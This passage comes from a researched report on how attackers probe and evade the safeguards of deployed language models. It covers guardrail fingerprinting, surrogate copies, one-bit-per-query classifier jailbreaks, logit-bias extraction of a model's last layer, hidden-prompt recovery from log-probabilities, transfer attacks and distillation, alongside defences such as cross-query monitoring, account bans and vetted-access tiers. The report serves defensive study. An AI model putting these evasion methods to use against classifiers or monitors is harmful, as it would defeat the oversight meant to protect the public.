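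Retraining a public guardrail does not necessarily disguise it. Two guardrails that other developers had trained from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for LlamaGuard. The attacker then knows which guardrail the hidden one was trained from, but not its exact parameters. Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters or companies' privately built guardrails, and they say the privately built ones are harder to identify. A guardrail's owner could use the same test to find out whether someone is using the guardrail without permission.

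If the guardrail is private, an attacker can try to build a surrogate that makes similar decisions. Yao, Xia and colleagues did this for three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (November 2025). With only query access, they trained a small open model using the systems' responses, including scores the systems gave to the surrogate's own answers. The queries cost less than $85. The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, which seems to suggest an almost perfect copy.

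That figure comes from multiple-choice questions about values in nine areas of philosophy and ethics, so it measures agreement on principles more than agreement on which requests to block. A more direct test used LlamaGuard to score how harmful the responses to jailbreak prompts were, where lower means safer. ChatGPT's responses averaged 0.025 and the surrogate's averaged 0.201. The gap was smaller on prompt injections, at 0.164 and 0.219. The surrogate was better at telling malicious prompts from harmless ones, with an accuracy between 84% and 90%.

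The surrogate may also have learned the model's own refusals as well as the guardrail's rules, because each response came from the model and its guardrail together. Yao and colleagues do not report testing whether jailbreaks prepared on the surrogate work against the commercial systems. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet had shown that attacks prepared on a copy with different parameters can work against the original, but MagNet was a small image defence with a published design.

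### One bit per query

Even a service that reveals as little as possible shows whether it has flagged a request, which is one bit of information. For a long time this seemed too little for an automated attack on the strongest deployed safeguards. Many earlier methods needed a classifier's scores or gradients, or the model's log-probabilities. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that one bit per query had been enough against two commercial safeguards. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

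Such a signal is difficult to use because most answers are predictable. If a strict classifier flags 999 of every 1,000 attempts, each answer gives the attacker only about 0.01 bits of information on average. Davies and colleagues found a way to get more informative answers, but withheld some details that an attacker would need to reproduce it.

In November 2025, the researchers tested the biological misuse safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They tested the attack on questions not used to develop it and scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. Without the attack, the average score was 0% on both systems.

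| Safeguard | Queries | Cost of queries | Average score with the attack | Best score within 50 queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with simple follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer and would be lower with them included. Even so, the result is very different from that of Anthropic's earlier public contest, where participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of these classifiers, for prizes of up to $15,000, and found only one universal jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they knew of no earlier successful automated attack of this kind against these safeguards.

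The few hundred dollars covers only the queries. Davies and colleagues also needed months of research and development, and experienced engineers who tried to reproduce the attack from the public paper found they would need to do substantial further work. Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop people with less skill, time and money. The attack targeted only the classifiers, so the researchers used a simple, known jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals.

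They also had accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Developing the attack triggers a very large number of flags, and an ordinary customer's account would probably have been closed long before the attack was ready. The experiment therefore shows that one bit per query is enough information for an attacker who is allowed to send hundreds of thousands of queries, but not that an ordinary customer could send that many.

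In May 2026, Anthropic researchers ran the attack themselves against the company's deployed classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that it evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers used only 25 harmful biology requests. They also developed the attack anew, so the result doesn't show whether the attack from the previous November still worked.

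Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a jailbroken model gives worse answers, which would limit the harm. Anthropic had earlier reported that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced the performance of each of the three models by less than 5%. Of the other 27 jailbreaks, the one that came closest to matching it evaded the classifiers on 84% of requests to two of the models and reduced performance by 10–14%. More elaborate disguises evaded the classifiers on 52–92% of requests but reduced performance by about a third. Zhu and colleagues measured performance on harmless biology questions and assume that the results carry over to harmful ones. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

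### Monitoring across queries

A classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot consider the thousands that came before it. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring patterns across many queries. One way to do this is to ban accounts that repeatedly trigger flags. A rough calculation shows why this could work. Cunningham and colleagues' newer system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a typical customer would trigger about five flags in 10,000 exchanges. If the service flagged a tenth of an attacker's queries, the attacker would trigger 1,000 flags in the same number of exchanges.

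At that rate, an attack with 660,000 queries would cause 66,000 flags. If the company closed an account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 660 accounts. Obtaining the accounts could cost far more than the queries, and the company might notice that they were sending similar requests.

Customers whose legitimate work concerns a restricted subject, such as virologists, may trigger many more flags than the average customer, particularly when a company blocks almost all biology requests, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5. A low limit on flags would then shut out these customers, while a high one would let attackers send more flagged queries.

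Monitoring also has to catch the attack while it is being developed. A finished attack of this kind works on new questions and triggers few flags, so the attacker could use it from a fresh account or share it. Attacks developed on a stand-in system are even harder to notice. The transferred attack in *STACK* needed at most 40 queries to the target per harmful request, not counting the checks used to select the attack.

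Changes to the classifier itself may slow an attacker down. After reproducing the attack of Davies and colleagues, Anthropic reported three preliminary findings:

- Probes, which read the model's internal activations, may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text.
- Training a classifier on successful examples may help it detect new ones.
- Switching at random between two similarly trained classifiers may help even if each is vulnerable on its own.

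Random switching and the deterministic check that Zhang and colleagues recommend address different attackers, although the two measures appear to conflict. Switching makes the feedback less reliable for an attacker trying to improve an attack step by step. But an attack that already fools one of the two classifiers will soon get through if it is repeated, since each attempt has an even chance of reaching the vulnerable one. Requiring both classifiers to approve every request would stop this, but it would take more computation and probably block more harmless requests.

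Yao and colleagues suggest changing a guardrail's rules over time so that an attacker's surrogate becomes outdated. This could force the attacker to start again, but spending another few hundred dollars on queries would deter few people who had already built the necessary software. Changing the rules would be a stronger deterrent if the attacker also lost hundreds of accounts with each new attempt.

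By 2026 Anthropic listed access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which analyses exchanges after they take place, among the measures it used besides its classifiers. It also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. Stolen details are a particular concern because some vetted customers can use the company's models without the classifiers. Anyone with access to such an account would not need to learn anything about the classifiers.

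UK AISI says it has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, although some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. The company described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially narrow.

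## What logits and log-probabilities give an attacker

An attacker learns the least from a query that returns only a yes-or-no verdict. Many companies offer their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote and to some of the alternatives. Developers use them to see how close a model came to choosing another word, and an attacker can use them to measure an attack's progress.

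### Four levels of output

| What the API returns | What the attacker learns from one query |
|---|---|
| All logits | The model's score for every token in its vocabulary |
| The top few log-probabilities | The scores of the likeliest tokens, typically 5 to 20 at each position |
| Text only | Which tokens the service chose |
| A refusal signal only | Whether the request got through |

A graded score guides an attacker faster than a yes or no because it shows improvements too small to change the answer. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and it refuses a certain request 99.9% of the time. The attacker changes a few words, and the refusal rate falls to 99%. Compliance is now ten times as likely, but an attacker who reads only text will probably see a refusal both times. Telling the two prompts apart would take several hundred attempts with each. If the service always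 picks the most likely token, the text won't differ. With log-probabilities, one query per prompt shows that the compliant token's score has risen from about −6.9 to −4.6, so the attacker can keep the change and look for the next one.

Attacks that need only a refusal signal exist, but the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers took 660,000 queries.

Log-probabilities come from the model, not from a separate filter. A gray-box attacker can compute the undefended model's log-probabilities on a private copy, so a service that runs an open model gains little by withholding those. The service's log-probabilities are informative when the defence changes them, as a hidden system prompt or private fine-tuning does. The attacker can detect the change by comparing them with the public model's, even if both systems return the same text, as long as the difference is too large to be a rounding error.

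### Stealing a model's last layer

When the weights are secret, log-probabilities can reveal some of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of commercial language models by querying their API.

The last layer is a single multiplication. Everything before it turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, the hidden state g(p). A matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state into logits:

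z(p) = W · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size h. In the open model LLaMA 7B, for example, 32,000 logits depend on a hidden state of only 4,096 numbers. Every list of logits the model can produce therefore lies in an h-dimensional space.

A toy model with h = 2 and five tokens shows how an attacker could use this. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The attacker sees only the logits in the last column, not W or the hidden states.

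| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits of the five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −2 |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | −1, 3, 2, −5, 4 |

The third list of logits is twice the first minus the second. The attacker can work out those two multipliers from the first two tokens alone, and the same multipliers give the correct logits for the other three. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, so only two lists are independent and h must be 2.

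The number of independent answers is the rank of the matrix Q that contains them all. Since Q is W multiplied by a matrix of hidden states,

rank(Q) ≤ h

and the two are equal once the attacker has used enough varied prompts, provided that W itself has rank h. Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every answer look slightly independent of the others. The attacker therefore computes Q's singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly become tiny. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method was off by at most one on five of six open models. On GPT-2 Small it found 757 instead of 768, and Carlini and colleagues discovered that this model really does use only 757 of its dimensions.

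The same answers also partly reveal W. In the toy case, the attacker can write the first two lists of logits side by side as a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (1, −2), which is W multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. The third row is the sum of the first two, just as in W, so the attacker has learned how the tokens relate to one another. But the attacker can't determine the original numbers in W from these logits, because a different W with correspondingly different hidden states would produce the same ones.

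A gray-box attacker may be able to remove this ambiguity. If a company takes a public model and privately retrains only the last layer, the attacker can compute the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1) and solve for W exactly. Carlini and colleagues point out that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used a very similar method in 2021 on models with a public encoder and a private final layer.

### Costs, results and the response

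Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also offered a logit bias, which let developers encourage or ban particular words by adding a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picked its next token. The researchers could use this bias to raise four tokens at a time into the top five and compare their scores with that of the token that would normally have come first. Each query therefore revealed four logits relative to that token's.

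To find the hidden size h, the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary, on each of slightly more than h prompts. For a hidden size of 2,048, that is about 4 million logits, or a million queries at four logits each. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
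|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were exactly right. The researchers recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. After allowing for the unknown multiplication, the recovered entries were almost identical to the real ones. The researchers then deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the hidden sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

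This is only one layer of the model. In LLaMA 7B, the matrix would have about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not linear. They also know of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. An attacker who had only this layer couldn't run the model or compute its gradients. The layer does reveal the model's width, which is a clue to the model's size, and the researchers say it might help with other attacks.

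OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive after Carlini and colleagues told them about it. The paper suggests that a provider could remove the logit bias, replace it with a list of banned tokens, or forbid customers to use it in the same query as log-probabilities. The provider could also add noise to the logits, but this makes them less useful to everyone. Another option is to pad the last layer with random values so that the model looks wider than it is. The researchers did this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

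### Log-probabilities that the API does not show

An API that returns only the top few log-probabilities can still expose the scores of other tokens if customers can set a logit bias. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how to recover the score of a token that never appears among the top few. The method requires an API that returns the log-probability of the most likely token and can be set to always choose that token.

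Suppose the most likely token has a log-probability of −0.2 and the attacker wants the log-probability of a rare one. The attacker adds a bias to the rare token's logit and checks whether it becomes the most likely token. A bias of 8 is enough and 4 is too small, so the attacker tries 6, which is too small, and then 7, which is enough. Each query halves the range, and the search eventually narrows to 6.7. This is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the rare token's is −0.2 − 6.7 = −6.9, a probability of about 0.1%. If the bias can be anything from 0 to 100, finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes 14 queries.

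Carlini and colleagues developed faster versions that test many tokens at once. Their best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities but keeping the bias therefore meant the attack needed about 15 times as many queries, but did not stop it. They also found a method for an API that returned only one log-probability and allowed only two values of bias, although its results were much less precise.

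An attacker can use log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts, which on some services are part of the defence. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from the log-probabilities of the first several tokens of the answer. On requests for code sent to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 60% of the hidden prompts word for word, compared with 17% for an earlier method that used only the text of the answers. On a set of more varied conversations, the rates were 13% and 1%. Recovery rates were lower for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, at 22% on the code requests and 5% on the conversations. The researchers also report strong results on hidden system messages.

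An attacker who has the weights can do the training privately, which helps because Nazir and colleagues trained on about 2 million prompts. The attack on the service itself may still take many queries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that the attack would need about 4,600 log-probabilities for each token of the answer. At 14 queries per log-probability, that is more than 60,000 queries per token, and the best results used 64 tokens. The faster methods of Carlini and colleagues would reduce this considerably if the API still allowed them.

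### What the top few log-probabilities are worth

An attacker can also use log-probabilities to get harmful text from a model without finding a better prompt. A model that refuses a request often still gives high scores to the tokens of a harmful answer. In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) examined 100 harmful answers and found that, for several models, more than 85% of the tokens were among the model's five most likely at that position. Their attack uses a small added network, trained on only 100 examples, to choose among the tokens the model has scored.

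The paper tested how much less effective the attack became as its access to Llama3-8B was restricted. The scores below are averages on the paper's own measure of how informative a harmful answer is, so higher scores are worse.

| What the attacker has | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text only, no attack | 0.39 |
| Text only, best prompt-based attack tested | 0.87 |
| The top five log-probabilities | 2.21 |
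| Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 3.05 |
| The model's weights | 3.44 |

Returning log-probabilities for only five tokens instead of about 128,000 reduced the attack's gain over no attack by only about a third. Some of that reduction may be due to chance, since five runs that differed only in their random starting values scored between 2.30 and 2.82. Removing the log-probabilities altogether would have made a much larger difference, at least for the attacks in this comparison.

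With only the top five log-probabilities, the attack scored 3.19 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the next best attack scored 1.38. On the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were 1.74 and 1.33. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model has more knowledge for the attack to extract. Against a version of Llama3-8B retrained with the circuit breakers defence, the attack scored 2.35 with the weights but only 0.75 with the top five log-probabilities. Restricting the output therefore protected a model far more when it also had a good defence of its own.

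Qian, Zhou and colleagues reported weaker results on OpenAI's models in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (October 2026). They use "grey-box" to mean that the attacker sees the top log-probabilities but not the weights. They first built a surrogate by learning from an open Llama model which kinds of text safety training discourages. This took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. They then combined the surrogate with the log-probabilities from OpenAI's API. The table compares their results with those of an older attack that changes only the prompt, on two standard sets of harmful requests.

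| Model | Request set | Older attack | With log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AdvBench | 52.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HarmBench | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 8.5% | 15.5% |

These percentages probably overstate the danger. Qian and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals, so a useless answer could pass. When a language model graded the severity of the GPT-4o answers from 1 to 5, the average on AdvBench was only 1.21. Both target models were old by then, and the attack succeeded more often on the weaker one.

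A developer can train a model to withstand this kind of interference. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, and an attacker who controls which tokens the model may use can suppress the refusal. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to give a harmless answer on a related topic instead of refusing. For example, a model asked how to steal from a museum might describe how museums protect their collections. The researchers tested the models with an attack that forces the answer to begin cooperatively and suppresses words associated with refusal.

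| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 13.1% |

Performance on four short tests of general ability hardly changed. An earlier defence, which trains models to return to refusing after a harmful start, left the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B at 59.4%. The training method mattered a lot. A common alternative method, used on the same data, left the success rate on Llama-3.2-3B at 72.6%.

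Rachidy and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, whereas Qian and colleagues' list of refusal phrases would have counted many deflections as successful attacks. The test attack closely resembled the training examples, which all began with similar cooperative phrases, and nobody adapted it to the defence. An attacker who knew about the deflection might also steer the model away from the harmless topic.

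### What the main APIs return in late 2026

The three largest providers have different policies. According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Create chat completion*, customers in October 2026 could request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position and set a logit bias between −100 and 100. OpenAI also offers log-probabilities in its newer Responses interface, but warns that the available settings depend on the model, particularly for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI does not state in the reference whether a logit bias still affects the log-probabilities customers receive, which would determine whether the cheapest version of Carlini and colleagues' attack could still work.

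Customers have found the limits on log-probability access by trial and error. In the OpenAI forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning switched off. Requests for more than one alternative token often failed with a server error. One user quoted an API message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

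Google has reduced access to log-probabilities. It introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them as a way to build more reliable applications. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them from Gemini 3 and 3.1 had begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. The reply gave no reason, so the change may not have been made for security. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues' attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on them and would not work in the same form on a model that doesn't return them.

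Anthropic returns the least information about token probabilities. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a version of Anthropic's API that accepts requests written for OpenAI's, and lists log-probabilities, the number of alternative tokens and the logit bias as settings that this version ignores. The document does not cover Anthropic's main API.

### Other features that return a graded signal

A provider that removes log-probabilities may still reveal similar information through other features, most clearly through fine-tuning services. A customer uploads prompts with the answers the model should learn, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them and usually reports the training loss. For a language model, this loss is normally the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the uploaded answers. The customer can therefore learn how probable a chosen text is under the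 model, even if the ordinary API returns only text. Labunets and colleagues showed in *Fun-tuning* (2025) that the loss values from Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini could guide a search for prompt injections. Providers can't easily remove these values, because customers need them to tell whether training is working.

Two settings combined can leak more than either alone. OpenAI once let customers request log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt, which gave them many scores from one query. It removed that combination of settings in 2023. Carlini and colleagues warn that randomness settings, such as temperature, could also reveal logits over a series of queries.

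An attacker who sees only text can still estimate token probabilities by repeating a query many times. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers per request, so 79 requests with the same prompt give more than 10,000 answers. If a token comes first in 1% of them, the attacker knows its probability to within about 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't work for very rare tokens, since one with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear.

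A score from the defence would help a gray-box attacker more than a score from the model. OpenAI lets developers check requests and answers with a moderation model, which they can set to block harmful text or only return scores. If a service built on an open model uses this moderation model as its hidden filter, an attacker who guesses this can open a developer account and get scores for any text, even though the service reveals only whether it has refused.

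## Whether withholding the weights keeps the model unknown

Limits on what an API returns protect a model only while its weights stay secret. An attacker without the weights cannot compute gradients directly. If the API returns scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one input number at a time, but for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels this takes 150,529 queries per gradient. Other estimates need fewer queries but are less accurate. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

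An attacker without the weights also can't read the model's internal activations or remove trained-in refusals by editing or retraining the model. A fine-tuning service partly restores the ability to remove refusals, since customers can change a private copy, but the provider can check the training data first.

Publishing the weights lets an attacker test attacks on every trained-in defence in private, with no query limit and no risk of an account ban. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple, well-known attacks often work even against defences designed to withstand tampering. Only the defences that a host runs around the model, such as a filter or a hidden system prompt, can stay secret, and they protect only that host's service.

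Withholding the weights doesn't make a model completely unknown. Queries have revealed the last layer of some commercial models, and an attacker may not need the rest if a similar enough model is available.

### Private versions of public models

Many companies build their private model by fine-tuning a public one. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well fine-tuning hides the private model. The attacker has the public model and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but does not know the fine-tuning data or settings and can't query the target while preparing the attack.

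The researchers took eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They fine-tuned each on five ordinary sets of tasks, such as coding and school mathematics, which gave them 40 private targets. They tried 100 harmful requests on each target and counted a success only if the same prompt worked on both the public model and its fine-tuned version.

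They ran two older attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, with and without the private weights, and compared them with PGP, a new attack designed to transfer. The table gives averages over all targets.

| Attack | Success with the private weights | Success with only the public weights |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 60% | 37% |
| PGP | not tested | 76% |

Hiding the fine-tuned weights more than halved GCG's success and cut AutoDAN's by over a third. But PGP did better on average without those weights than either older attack did with them, although AutoDAN with the weights beat PGP on four of the eight model families. PGP might do better still with the weights, so these figures don't show that hiding them is useless.

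PGP uses a public model's activations to predict which jailbreak prompts are likely to keep working after fine-tuning, and favours those prompts. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a public model in several ways and recorded which jailbreaks still worked. For one Llama 2 model, a simple classifier using the public model's activations correctly predicted the outcome on a further, unseen version about 75% of the time. Their explanation is that harmless fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure in place, including its weaknesses.

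To attack each target, they practised on the other four fine-tuned versions of the same public model. This may have made some targets easier, since practice on one coding model could help in attacking another. The mathematics model had no such close relative, yet among the Llama-2-7B versions the attack succeeded against it 69% of the time, compared with 66% to 78% for the other four.

The 40 targets had no extra defence. Tan and colleagues also tested a situation closer to the gray-box case, in which a company privately trains a public model to refuse more requests. In this test, which covered four of the model families, the attacker still prepared the attack entirely on the public model, without accounting for the defence.

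| What the company added | Average success of PGP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| A reminder in the prompt to answer safely | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of refusals | 65% |
| Fine-tuning to recognise harmful intent | 60% |
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful internal activations | 59% |
| PGP-Guard, the researchers' own defence | 25% |

Apart from PGP-Guard, the best of these stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. So not knowing the private safety training did little to hinder an attacker who knew the public model.

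### Fine-tuning from a secret starting point

Before fine-tuning, PGP-Guard uses a secret key to alter the public model without changing its answers. Suppose the model multiplies two internal numbers, 3 and 4, to get 12. If the company doubles the first and halves the second, the product is still 12. But raising the first number by 0.1 now adds 0.2 to the product instead of 0.4. Fine-tuning therefore follows a different path, and the finished model shares fewer of the public model's weaknesses.

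The defence also shuffles the units within layers. Shuffling alone should make little difference, because ordinary training treats all the units alike, so most of the protection presumably comes from the rescaling. Tan and colleagues found no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and only the key is secret. To test the key, the researchers guessed ten random keys for each of three public models and fine-tuned a surrogate with each guess, which took about 12 hours on a graphics processor. The best guess for each model gave an average attack success rate of 29.9%, not much above the 25% for an attacker who ignored the defence. But each attempt used only one key, whereas the attack that broke MagNet looked for inputs that worked on 32 copies at once.

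Tan and colleagues accept that an attacker who obtained the protected weights could work out an approximate key. The defence therefore depends on keeping both the weights and the key secret. Replacing a leaked key would require fine-tuning the model again.

### Copies trained on the model's answers

If the target is not derived from a public model, an attacker can try to approximate it by training a surrogate on its answers. This worked well in 2016 against early image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google.

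Training one language model on another's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

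Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. Many of the prompts also looked harmless individually. According to Anthropic, the pattern became clear only when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from coordinated accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

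Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified them from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

The campaigns mainly targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. A copy with those skills would help someone prepare a jailbreak only if it also shared Claude's weaknesses, and Anthropic reports no test of whether it would. It may not, because a distilled copy learns only from answers, whereas the fine-tuned models that Tan and colleagues attacked had inherited their internal structure directly from a public model.

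Distillation may matter more because it can make a jailbreak unnecessary. Anthropic argues that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so anyone who can run it gets some of the same abilities without those safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier for distillation. The company passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that the copy learns from weaker answers.

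### Transfer from unrelated open models

The easiest surrogate to obtain is an open model unrelated to the target. Early automated jailbreaks sometimes transferred between language models, and one version of GCG encourages this by optimising each prompt on several models at once. Tan and colleagues tested this version, using two small models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, to optimise the prompts. The attack succeeded 40.2% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but only 0.6% to 21.8% of the time on versions of the other seven public models. The rate was lowest for Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family as Llama-2-7B.

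Two techniques that help attacks transfer between image classifiers never exceeded 12% on the language models, even when the attacker started from the correct public model.

PGP transferred much better. The researchers prepared attacks on each of the eight public models and tried them on fine-tuned versions of the others. Many of these mismatched pairs had success rates above 60%. Success depended heavily on the source model, and attacks prepared on Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% success on the other models. Attacks prepared on the target's own ancestor usually worked best. The one exception was Qwen-7B, whose attacks worked better on a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's model than on a fine-tuned version of Qwen-7B itself.

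An attacker who is wrong about a model's origin may therefore still succeed. These results also suggest that some earlier failures to transfer came from weak attacks rather than differences between the models. But all the targets were open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters, and they had no separate filters in this test, so the results are weak evidence about a much larger commercial model behind several classifiers. The transferred attack in *STACK* did get past classifiers on 33% of requests, though its target was also built from open models.

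### Access based on who the user is

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some users fewer safeguards than others. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 large organisations and more than 40 others would receive an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model too good at exploiting such flaws for general release. In June, it said it would add about 150 organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

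A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* again described the Fable and Mythos versions as one model.

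The model therefore stays the same, and only the defence changes with the user's identity. Someone with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could send them the same request and see what the cybersecurity classifiers had changed, without needing the weights. A gray-box attacker can similarly compare a service with a private copy of an open model. But someone with access to both versions would have little reason to attack Fable 5 for help with hacking, because Mythos 5 would already provide it.

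Before launch, outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Outside researchers later got past the cybersecurity safeguards.

In October 2026, the company replaced a single level of vetted access with three. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Approved users |
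|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks to test a system's security | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

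Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. Red Team Access requires evidence such as professional certificates or earlier test reports. Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier.

OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, it added more tiers and gave the highest ones a fine-tuned model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. By May, there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with examples. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines a request to demonstrate a published software flaw, while the version for vetted users builds a demonstration. The vetted users' version declines a request to try the flaw on a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

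The middle level uses the same model with fewer refusals from classifiers. For the top level, OpenAI trained the model to be more permissive, and says this was not meant to make it much more capable. Some of the difference between OpenAI's levels is therefore in the weights, whereas Anthropic says Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards around it.

### Shared, stolen and resold accounts

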